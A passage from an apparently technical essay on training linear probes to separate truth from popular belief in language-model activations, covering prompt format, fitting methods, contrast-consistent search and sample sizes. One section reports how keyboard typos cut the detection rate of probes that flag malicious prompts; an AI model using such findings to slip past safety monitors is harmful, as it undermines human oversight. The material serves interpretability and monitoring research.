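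A third class would also be useful for consensus, because a probe that can only output "believed" or "disbelieved" will misclassify any claim on which a population has no view.

### Raw text and chat format

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed template, with special markers around each message. A researcher can enter a statement as raw text or inside this template, and the choice changes the activations.

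Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on raw text, then tested them on new statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets placed in a user's message. The AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B, compared with about 0.98 for probes trained and tested in the same format. But at layers 24 to 30 of the Llama model, the AUROC fell to chance. This casts doubt on some of their other results, including the comparison between era-true and era-disbelieved statements, because those results also come from applying a raw-text probe to chat-format activations at layer 30 of the Llama model.

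The chat format also shifts the scores, which rescaling can correct. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled theirs to compare different models. If m₀ is the average score of known false statements and m₁ that of known true ones, a score s becomes

(s − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

False statements now score 0 on average, and true ones score 1. For instance, if the raw averages are −4 and 2, a raw score of −1, halfway between them, becomes 0.5. This corrects for a change of format only if the known statements are also in the new format.

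The template adds markers after the statement, so the statement's last token is not the last token of the input. Sturgeon and colleagues recorded activations at the statement's last token. Putting the statement in the model's reply instead of the user's message made no significant difference to their results.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

Marks and Tegmark left out any instruction when they recorded activations, so that the prompt wouldn't prime the model to consider whether a statement was true. Poulis and colleagues tested a prompt with an instruction, putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. They read the activation at the colon. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

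For simple statements about cities, adding a question about correctness gave a truth direction almost at right angles to the one from bare statements. Probes trained on the bare statements also had much lower AUROC at some layers when tested on the same statements with the question added. The wording of the question mattered much less, since different wordings gave similar directions.

The question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25 of 32, a probe trained on bare one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, and 1.0 with a question. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly without a question but averaged 0.96 with one. However, with "Is the following correct?", a probe trained on three-step sums reached only 0.59 on new sums of the same kind. No question made probes trained on simple facts work well on statements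 that required counting, such as how many of five cities are in Germany.

Control prompts helped narrow down the cause. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. Replacing the question with the meaningless "Green table running bright." also changed the truth direction, though by less, and didn't improve transfer. The most revealing control kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", so that the probe was applied to the activation at the statement's full stop. The direction was then close to the one from bare statements.

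So the question has its main effect after the statement, just before the model answers. A probe at that position may be detecting the answer the model is about to give rather than an assessment it makes of every statement. Marks and Tegmark saw something similar when they took the activations at the end of a prompt ending in "This statement is:" and converted them directly into next-word predictions. The top candidates were words like "true" and "TRUE".

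If we asked "Is the following correct?" when training the truth probe and "Do most people believe the following?" when training the consensus probe, the different prompts would probably make the two directions differ even if the model represented truth and consensus in the same way. We can avoid this by using bare statements for both probes, or by recording every statement under both questions and training both probes on each set of activations.

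### Typos and unfamiliar wording

Small errors in a statement can greatly change its activations. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) replaced single letters in prompts with neighbouring letters on the keyboard. At the token with the typo, the activation turned by 43° to 56° on average in three models. For comparison, the last activations of two different prompts were about 35° apart in one of those models, Llama-3.1-8B. The effect of the typo fell to less than 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens.

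To see whether this matters in practice, David and colleagues tested probes that detect malicious prompts. They set each probe's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then measured how many percentage points its detection rate lost when they added errors:

| What the probe reads | About three small errors, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
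| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, through a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |

The errors near the end lowered the last-token probe's AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993, so AUROC can stay high despite a large loss at a fixed cut-off. Adding a short fixed text after the prompt and reading the activation there was the most effective remedy, reducing the loss from 12.0 points to 0.6. Training on prompts with typos reduced it to 3.7 points.

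Truth probes may be more sensitive to typos because the statements are short. In an eight-token sentence, every typo is within ten tokens of the full stop. Adding fixed text to the end of each statement might help here too, but it would change the prompt, so the training statements would need the same ending.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested truth probes on statements they had altered by adding typos and stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. On simple true and false statements in their original form, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC declined steadily as the statements' average perplexity rose, meaning that the text was less predictable to the model. The model's answers when asked whether each statement was true were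 even more sensitive to the changes.

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the dataset, so the decline occurred because true and false statements had become harder to separate in the activations, not because a probe was tested on unfamiliar text. Some of this is unavoidable, since a typo in a name can make it impossible to tell which city a statement is about. But that doesn't explain the decline with Yoda-style word order, which leaves the names intact.

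Old-fashioned vocabulary could therefore weaken a probe's reading of statements about historical beliefs. If a truth probe separates true from false less clearly among statements about the aether or miasma than among statements about cities, unfamiliar wording is one possible explanation. Comparing the perplexity of the two groups is a quick way to check this.

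## Fitting a direction to the activations

Fitting a probe means using the saved activations and labels to choose the weights w and the offset b in s = w·h + b. The simplest method computes two averages and subtracts one from the other.

### The difference between two averages

Let μ₁ be the average activation of the true training statements and μ₀ the average activation of the false ones. The mass-mean direction is

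w = μ₁ − μ₀.

For a consensus probe, the two averages are over believed and disbelieved statements instead. Li and colleagues used the difference between two averages to shift a model's activations, and Marks and Tegmark turned it into a probe.

A natural cut-off is halfway between the two averages, which gives b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2. Marks and Tegmark instead centre the data by subtracting the overall average from every activation, and leave out b. The two approaches are equivalent if half the statements are true. If 75% are true, the overall average lies three quarters of the way from μ₀ to μ₁, so a centred probe with no offset will classify too many true statements as false, and the halfway point is the better choice.

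When we combine datasets with different shares of true statements, centring each one on its own average first keeps topic differences out of the mass-mean direction. Without centring, if 70% of the city statements are true but only 30% of the vocabulary statements are, μ₁ − μ₀ partly points from vocabulary towards cities, and the probe will partly detect the topic. Centring a single dataset doesn't change the direction.

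### Why the best classifier can point elsewhere

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. True statements average (0.5, 0) and false ones average (−0.5, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates follow a bell curve with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

The mass-mean probe uses only x₁. Each class average is half a standard deviation from the cut-off at zero, so the probe classifies about 69% of statements correctly.

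Now try the score x₁ − 0.8x₂. The average of x₂ is the same in both classes, so the gap between the average scores is still 1. But the variance of the score within each class falls from 1 to

1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36,

which is a standard deviation of 0.6. Each average is now 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 standard deviations from the cut-off, and accuracy rises to about 80%.

An activation at (0.5, 1) shows why this works. Its first coordinate, x₁, equals the average for true statements, so the mass-mean probe classifies it as true. But x₁ tends to be high when x₂ is high, as it is here. Among statements with x₂ = 1, x₁ averages −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 for false statements and 1.3 for true ones. A value of 0.5 is much closer to 0.3, so the statement is probably false, with about a 30% probability of being true.

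To find the best weights in general, we need the covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. We compute it after subtracting from each activation the average of its own class. The best direction maximises the squared gap between the average scores divided by the variance of the scores within a class:

(w·(μ₁ − μ₀))² / (wᵀΣw).

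Setting the derivative to zero gives, up to a scaling factor,

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

In the example this is (2.78, −2.22), which points the same way as (1, −0.8). Statisticians have known the method since 1936 as Fisher's linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark also describe it as whitening the activations, which means stretching and rotating the space until they vary equally in every direction, and then taking the difference between the averages.

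In this example, making a statement true changes only x₁, so the truth direction is (1, 0). The best classifier points 39° away from it. The classifier gives x₂ a large negative weight because x₂ helps predict the noise in x₁, even though x₂ alone contains no information about truth. So a probe can classify statements very well and still be a poor guide to where the model represents truth.

The correction also depends on the correlation staying the same. If we keep both probes and test them on new data where only the correlation has changed, we get:

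| Correlation in the new data | Mass-mean direction | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69% | 80% |
| 0 | 69% | 65% |
| −0.8 | 69% | 62% |

Marks and Tegmark therefore use the corrected form only when the test and training statements come from the same dataset, and the plain difference otherwise.

With 1,600 statements and 8,192 coordinates, Σ has no inverse, because the statements don't vary at all in most directions. The usual fix is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting, which pulls the result back towards the mass-mean direction. In the example, λ = 1 gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.4), with an accuracy of about 76%, and a very large λ gives (1, 0) again.

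### Logistic regression

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)),

and looks for the w and b that make the training labels as probable as possible. If y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, it minimises

−average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The first part is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second part, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. It equals a constant λ times half the sum of the squared weights.

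If each class follows a bell curve with the same covariance, the log-odds that a statement is true are exactly a weighted sum of its coordinates, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data of this kind, logistic regression finds the corrected direction. In the two-dimensional example, it would find (1, −0.8).

The penalty λ strongly affects the direction when there are more coordinates than statements. A linear probe can then usually fit any set of labels, including random ones, so 100% training accuracy is not evidence that it will generalize. Without a penalty, the weights keep growing during training, and their direction approaches the one that separates the two classes by the widest gap. With a very strong penalty, the weights stay close to zero, the probe gives every statement a probability near 50%, and (if the classes are balanced) the direction approaches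 the mass-mean direction, μ₁ − μ₀.

Researchers usually choose λ by trying values a factor of ten apart and keeping the one that works best on held-out statements. The scikit-learn library instead uses a constant C, where a larger C means a weaker penalty. It weighs the penalty against the sum of the errors rather than their average, so λ = 1/(Cn) for n statements. If C stays at its default of 1, the penalty per statement therefore weakens as the training set grows. Schouten and colleagues kept the library's default settings, so this presumably applies to their probes.

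Standardising means dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation. Without it, the penalty favours coordinates with large values, because a small weight on them is enough to change the score. Standardising also changes the mass-mean direction, so that in the original units each coordinate's weight is its mean difference divided by its variance. This is roughly the covariance correction with the correlations ignored. It would not help in the two-dimensional example, where both variances are already about 1 and the problem is the correlation. We should compute the averages and standard deviations from the training statements only, and convert the weights back to the original units before comparing directions or adding them to activations.

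The last choice is the cut-off. A cut-off halfway between the two classes is reasonable when both kinds of mistake are equally bad and both classes are equally common. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, needed a different cut-off because their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks among ordinary traffic to Google's Gemini models. They minimised a weighted error rate on validation data, counting the rate of false alarms ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. For a truth probe, it is sensible to give the four combinations of truth and consensus equal weight, because otherwise the statements on which the two labels agree will mostly determine the cut-off.

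### Keeping consensus out of the truth direction

The mass-mean method is particularly vulnerable to overlapping labels. Suppose a model represents truth along a unit vector u and consensus along a perpendicular unit vector v. A true statement adds u to the activation and a false one subtracts it. A believed statement adds v and a disbelieved one subtracts it.

Take the earlier set of 1,000 statements in which the labels agree on 950. Among the 500 true statements, 475 add v and 25 subtract it, for an average of 0.9v. Among the false ones the average is −0.9v. So the mass-mean truth direction is

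μ₁ − μ₀ = 2u + 1.8v,

which is nearly half consensus. By the same calculation, the mass-mean consensus direction is 1.8u + 2v. The cosine between the two is 0.99, although the model in this example represents truth and consensus at right angles.

The covariance correction helps if the activations aren't too noisy. Statements on which the labels differ create variation along v within each class, and the correction reduces the weight on directions that vary within a class. If the remaining noise in each coordinate has variance 0.1, the weight on v falls from 90% of the weight on u to 31%. With a noise variance of 1, it falls only to 76%.

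A better solution is to average each of the four cells separately. Write TB for true and believed, TD for true and disbelieved, FB for false and believed, and FD for false and disbelieved. Then

truth direction = ½[(μ_TB − μ_FB) + (μ_TD − μ_FD)]

consensus direction = ½[(μ_TB − μ_TD) + (μ_FB − μ_FD)].

Each difference in the first line compares true with false statements of equal popularity, so v cancels and leaves 2u. The second line leaves 2v. For logistic regression, weighting the statements so that every cell has the same total weight serves the same purpose. Neither method works if a cell is empty, and an average over only 25 statements is noisy, so collecting a balanced set is still better.

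### Which directions change the model's answers

The direction that classifies best may not be the feature's own direction, so we need a way to compare directions besides how well they classify. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to a model's activations and measured how much the model's answers changed.

Their prompt contained two Spanish vocabulary statements marked TRUE or FALSE, then a third statement followed by "This statement is:". They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" as the next word. They then added the probe's direction to the activations over the third statement's last word and full stop if the statement was false, or subtracted it if the statement was true, and measured the difference again. None of the probes had seen Spanish vocabulary in training.

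They report the effect as the change divided by the normal gap between true and false statements. Suppose the measured difference averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the intervention did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.

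The table shows the effects on false statements, followed by those on true statements:

| Training data | Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.54, 1.02 |
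| | Mass-mean | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.18, 0.46 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

On the smaller model, the mass-mean direction had a much larger effect than the logistic regression direction every time, even though the probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. That fits the two-dimensional example. On the larger model, the differences were mostly small, and the logistic regression direction sometimes had the larger effect.

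Part of the gap on the smaller model may come from how Marks and Tegmark scaled the directions. They made each one just long enough to raise the average false statement to the average true statement's score on that probe. In the two-dimensional example, scaling the mass-mean direction this way moves the average false statement from (−0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0), which is the average true statement. Scaling the direction (1, −0.8) the same way moves it only to (0.11, −0.49). In general, if the cosine between a probe's direction and the mass-mean direction is 0.3, the shift covers 0.3², or 9%, of the distance between the class averages. So logistic regression may have had less effect partly because its shift was smaller. Trying several lengths for each direction would show whether it did.

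In the bottom rows of the table, a mass-mean direction trained only to separate probable from improbable text, with no truth labels, had an effect of about 0.7 on false statements in both models. An effect in this test is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the effect arises because true vocabulary statements are also much more probable than false ones. Consensus could also explain it, since people generally agree on what common Spanish words mean. To test whether a direction represents truth, we would have to shift the model's activations along it for popular misconceptions and check that the model changes its answer about whether they are true but not about whether most people believe them.

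### A linear probe with the wrong training settings

Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has one best solution, and standard solvers find it reliably. Researchers who also train larger probes sometimes fit the linear one with the same general-purpose optimiser, which can fail badly.

Kramár and colleagues tested their probe designs on 12 public classification datasets, using activations from the open model Gemma 2 9B. Their linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for a logistic-regression baseline from earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues. On TruthfulQA the scores were 0.79 and 0.93, and on a dataset about virtue ethics they were 0.67 and 0.99. On some easier tasks, such as recognising technology news, the linear probe did as well as the baseline.

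Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap between their probe and the baseline to their training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least 10 or 100 times as many parameters. The random starting weights can't explain the gap, because the team trained each probe from 100 different starting points and picking the best one added only about 0.014. They used the AdamW optimiser for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. AdamW changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so no weight could move much further than 0.1, and training may have stopped too early. The baseline also came from different code, so the two probes may differ in other ways.

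We might conclude from the lower score alone that the model barely represents the property, or represents it nonlinearly. This is a particular danger when comparing truth with consensus, because if the optimiser suits one set of labels better, the other property will look less well represented. An easy safeguard is to use a standard solver for both probes, run it until the weights stop changing, and compare the result with the mass-mean probe, which needs no optimiser. A logistic regression that does much worse than mass-mean on held-out statements from the same dataset probably has a training problem.

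### Contrast-consistent search

All of these methods reproduce any mistakes in the labels, and they can't be trained on questions that nobody can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which works without truth labels. CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions of it, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No", exactly one of which is true.

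Before fitting anything, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. Otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting the last word. It then looks for a linear probe that gives the "Yes" version a probability p₊ of being true and the "No" version a probability p₋, so as to minimise the average over all pairs of

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

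The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues try both and report whichever gives the higher accuracy on the test set, so even a random probe will average somewhat above 50%. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

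CCS still depends on people to choose its data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that the method needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases, even though it doesn't need labels for them.

#### Why the loss doesn't single out truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* contains a proof that takes only a few lines. Pick any yes-or-no property of the questions, and let g be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for those that don't. Now consider a probe with p₊ = g and p₋ = 1 − g. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is

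(g + 1 − g − 1)² + min(g, 1 − g)² = 0.

No probe can do better, whatever the property is. A second theorem in the paper shows that, with a slightly corrected loss, any probe can be altered to give any other set of answers with the same loss.

Let g be 1 when most people would answer "Yes". The resulting consensus probe has zero loss, as does a perfect truth probe, but the two give opposite answers on every popular misconception. Adding more misconceptions to the data doesn't help distinguish them, because the loss doesn't use labels and is the same for either answer.

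The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. The paper's experiments address both questions. In one experiment, half of the film review prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

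This can happen because a model can also represent combinations, such as "positive with Banana, or negative with Shed", which flip between the two versions of a pair, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both versions equal probabilities and have a high loss, because both end in the same word. Consensus flips between the two versions by itself, so a probe can detect it without such a combination.

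In an experiment closer to consensus, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, then gave her opinion of each review, chosen at random. The CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The paper notes that they may only have detected whether Alice's word ("positive" or "negative") matched the answer at the end, which requires no representation of anyone's beliefs. In a companion post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe how they tried to show that CCS can find the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance. They got inconsistent probes with low accuracy, and couldn't tell whether the idea, the model or their code was at fault. The CCS loss provably can't distinguish truth from consensus, but there is little direct evidence that CCS picks up a real population's beliefs.

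#### Repairs and replies

Laurito and colleagues reduce the effect of distractions like "Banana" by averaging the two activations in each pair, grouping similar pairs, and centring and scaling each group separately. With the random words added, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, while logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. Averaging a pair cancels anything that flips between the two versions, so the grouping can't remove truth or consensus. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it is simulating.

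Schouten and colleagues changed the loss to find a plane across which the two activations of each pair are mirror images. This makes training more stable, but a consensus direction could satisfy the condition just as well as a truth direction.

The main defence of CCS is that few features of a language model behave consistently under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* discusses a version of this argument from Burns, who accepts that there may be several such features but expects few enough that researchers could list them all and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. The paper replies that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. It also cites Roger, who found several different probes with low CCS loss and high accuracy. The disagreement is still open because neither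 side has counted the features.

Two candidate directions are enough to make it unclear whether a probe tracks truth or consensus, so the exact number of candidates hardly matters here. If Burns is right that there are few, a modest number of misconceptions with reliable labels would show which is which. That seems workable to me only because it brings labels back in at the last step.

Burns and colleagues also tested CCS by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. So CCS can find something other than the answer the model is about to give. But the questions were on subjects such as the tone of a review or the topic of an article, where the correct answer and the popular answer are nearly always the same.

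The critics concede that labels also have problems, since people can't supply correct ones for questions beyond their knowledge, and they don't claim to know which difficulty is worse. When reliable labels exist, as they do for well-documented misconceptions, it makes sense to use them. CCS is most attractive for questions that nobody can label, but nobody can check whether it has found the truth or a popular mistake on those questions.

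## How many statements a probe needs

A few dozen labelled statements can be enough for a probe to classify new statements of the same kind well, but estimating its direction accurately usually takes hundreds or thousands. Telling truth from consensus depends mostly on the number of discordant statements, where the two disagree, so adding ordinary facts helps little.

### Why training accuracy is uninformative

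Suppose we want a probe to give every true training statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1. Each statement gives one equation, w·h = 1 or w·h = −1, where h is the statement's activation and the unknowns are the coordinates of the probe's weight vector w. If there are no more statements than coordinates, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. Sturgeon and colleagues had 1,600 statements and 8,192 coordinates, so an unpenalised linear probe could fit any of the 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible labellings.

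Even with more statements than coordinates, a probe can fit many labellings. Cover's theorem from 1965, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates, gives the exact number. For n activations with d coordinates, a linear probe without an offset can fit

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

labellings, where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1. (The theorem assumes that any d of the activations are linearly independent.) An offset b works like one extra coordinate. For the four corners of a square, which have two coordinates plus the offset, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions are those that give diagonally opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

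When n is exactly 2d, the formula gives half of all labellings as separable. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) describes Cover's result that the change around this point is abrupt in high dimensions, with balanced random labels almost always separable below 2d examples and almost never above. With 4,096 coordinates, the threshold is about 8,200 statements. Unbalanced labels are easier to separate, and if 90% of them are the same, Candès and Sur's formula puts the threshold at about 16,000. They also show that the threshold rises when the labels depend on the activations. Their proof assumes that activations follow a bell curve, so these numbers are only a guide for language models, but few truth datasets have close to that many statements.

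We have to test a probe on statements it wasn't trained on. We should also shuffle the training labels, refit the probe with the same settings, and test it on the held-out statements with their real labels, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) did. Shuffling keeps the share of each label but removes any link between labels and activations. Training accuracy may still be 100%, but the held-out AUROC should be about 0.5.

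A probe trained on shuffled labels can have an AUROC well above 0.5 if we pick the best of many results. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes for whether answers to medical questions were correct, using four models and four styles of writing. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.49 over all layers, but the best layer reached as much as 0.62. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77. If we report the best layer for the real probe, we should compare it with the best layer for the shuffled one.

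Shuffling labels within groups can help distinguish truth from consensus. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among examples from the same position in a model's chain of reasoning. Each position kept its success rate, so a probe could do well on the shuffled labels only by detecting the position. We can also shuffle truth labels separately among believed and disbelieved statements. A probe trained on these labels can learn consensus but nothing else about truth. In the earlier set of 1,000 statements, where truth and consensus labels agree on 950, this probe could score 95% against the real truth labels. A truth probe therefore has to beat 95% to show that it detects more than consensus.

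In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ran the random-label check mentioned earlier on single words. They gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so memorising words helped even on new sentences. A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Training on fewer sentences widened the gap between real and random labels, which suggests that real parts of speech take fewer examples to learn. For statements about cities, a similar control would give each country a random label and test the probe on new cities. A high score would show that the probe can easily memorise countries.

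A probe trained on too few examples can also miss information that is present in the activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) included a control to check whether its probes were sensitive enough. The score on this control rose from 0.39 with about 218 training examples to 0.62 with 421 and 0.75 with 852. With only the smallest set, we might have concluded that the activations didn't contain the information.

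### The noise in a mass-mean direction

For a mass-mean probe, we can calculate how far the direction is likely to be from the underlying direction, meaning the one that unlimited data would give. We write Δ for the distance between the two class averages along the underlying direction, and assume that activations have variance σ² around their class average in each of d coordinates.

Averaging n statements reduces the variance of each coordinate to σ²/n. Subtracting one class average from the other adds their variances, so the error in each coordinate of the estimated direction has variance 2σ²/n. Across all d coordinates, the error's squared length is about 2dσ²/n.

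In thousands of dimensions, a random error is nearly at right angles to the underlying direction. By Pythagoras, the estimated direction therefore has a length of about √(Δ² + 2dσ²/n), and its cosine with the underlying direction is about

Δ / √(Δ² + 2dσ²/n).

Take d = 4,096, σ = 1 and Δ = 6. With ten statements per class, the error has a squared length of 819, compared with 36 for the underlying difference, and the cosine is only 0.21. The table also shows the expected accuracy on new statements, and the cosine between two probes trained on separate samples of the same size:

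| Statements per class | Cosine with underlying direction | Accuracy on new statements | Cosine between two such probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 73% | 0.04 |
| 80 | 0.51 | 94% | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 98% | 0.47 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 99.6% | 0.78 |

The accuracy depends on the gap between the classes along the estimated direction, which is Δ times the cosine. With 80 statements per class, each class's average is 0.51 × 6/2 = 1.53 standard deviations from the cut-off, which gives 94% accuracy. The last column is the square of the first cosine, because the two probes share only their component along the underlying direction.

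So a probe can classify 94% of new statements correctly while its direction is 59° off. Here, 80 statements per class may be plenty if we only want to classify statements, but we need many more to compare the direction with another one or add it to a model's activations.

The example also shows how misleading training accuracy is. With ten statements per class, it would be 100% even if Δ were zero, because each training statement's random scatter is part of its class average, and that alone puts the statement on the right side of the cut-off.

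The assumption of equal noise in every coordinate is pessimistic. Activations usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in most others. The quantity that matters is the total variance over all coordinates, which replaces dσ² in the formula. If only 400 of the 4,096 coordinates had variance 1 and the rest had almost none, ten statements per class would give a cosine of 0.56 instead of 0.21. (A few coordinates with enormous variance could make things worse than the formula suggests, which is one reason to standardise.)

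Other linear probes improve with data in a similar way. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied probes that separate examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random examples. They proved that the variance of the probe's direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples and the concept examples stay fixed. They proved this for penalised logistic regression and the difference of averages, among other methods, and found the same pattern in experiments.

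That leaves out the noise from the concept examples. For a mass-mean direction with n₁ true and n₀ false statements, the squared error is dσ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), so the smaller class limits the precision. In our example, 50 statements of each kind give a cosine of 0.42. Adding only false statements can't raise it above 0.55, which we could reach by adding 50 more of each kind.

#### Ten probes for the same property

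Noisy directions are common in practice. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten logistic regression probes to detect toxic responses from the small model Gemma-3-1B, each on a different 500 samples from the same dataset. The cosine similarity between pairs of probes averaged only 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33.

If the errors in the ten directions are independent and about equally large, each probe has a cosine of about √0.25 = 0.5 with the direction they share. Only about 22% of the model's responses were toxic, so each probe may have had little more than 100 toxic examples. Even so, held-out probes detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.96 after Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way.

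Wehner and Fritz regard this diversity as useful for combining probes, but it is a problem for comparing truth with consensus. These toxicity probes had a cosine of 0.25 even though they all measured the same property, so the same cosine between a truth probe and a consensus probe would not by itself show that the model represents truth and consensus quite differently.

We can correct for this by training two truth probes and two consensus probes, each on a separate sample. Suppose the two truth probes have a cosine of 0.36 with each other, and the two consensus probes have a cosine of 0.25. Even if the underlying truth and consensus directions were identical, we would expect a cosine of only √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.3 between a truth probe and a consensus probe. If we measure 0.15, we estimate that the underlying directions have a cosine of 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. The correction becomes unreliable when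 the cosines in the denominator are close to zero.

### More statements or more kinds of statement

The noise formula assumes that the new statements resemble the training statements. When they don't, the variety of the training statements can matter much more than their number. The standard evidence comes from a study of older models, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA with activations from LLaMA2-7b-chat. The probe scored 82% on held-out TruthfulQA examples but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, barely better than guessing. A mass-mean probe fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% on the other datasets.

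Liu and colleagues then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task, such as answering questions and turning tables of facts into text. They tested on eight datasets from three other types. Average accuracy rose to 69% with logistic regression and 70% with mass-mean, compared with 65% for asking the model. On Mistral-7b, the mass-mean probe reached 77%. Accuracy generally rose as they added more types of task.

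Ten training examples per dataset, or about 400 in total, worked about as well as 800 per dataset. Liu and colleagues also used another 100 labelled examples from each dataset, or 4,100 in all, to choose which attention heads the probes would use.

In our noise example, 200 statements per class were enough for 98% accuracy on new statements of the same kind, so it isn't surprising that Liu and colleagues' probes stopped improving early. Their remaining errors probably came from differences between tasks or from facts the models hadn't learned, and more examples from the same datasets wouldn't fix either problem. The task may also have been easier than it looks, because in many of the datasets the correct answers came from the original dataset while GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, so a probe could separate them partly by style.

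#### What determines the number

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured the effect of data quantity more systematically. He trained probes for three properties of conversations: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply could harm someone, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. He did not train a probe for truth. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the tests covered 14 kinds of conversation, four to six for each property. The main results use Gemma-3-27B-IT.

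For each property, Checkervarty trained probes on 10, 30, 80, 110, 170, 350 and 590 conversations, usually with eight random samples of each size. He defined the saturation point as the smallest size after which no further doubling of the data improves the AUROC by more than 0.01. He also fitted a curve to the results,

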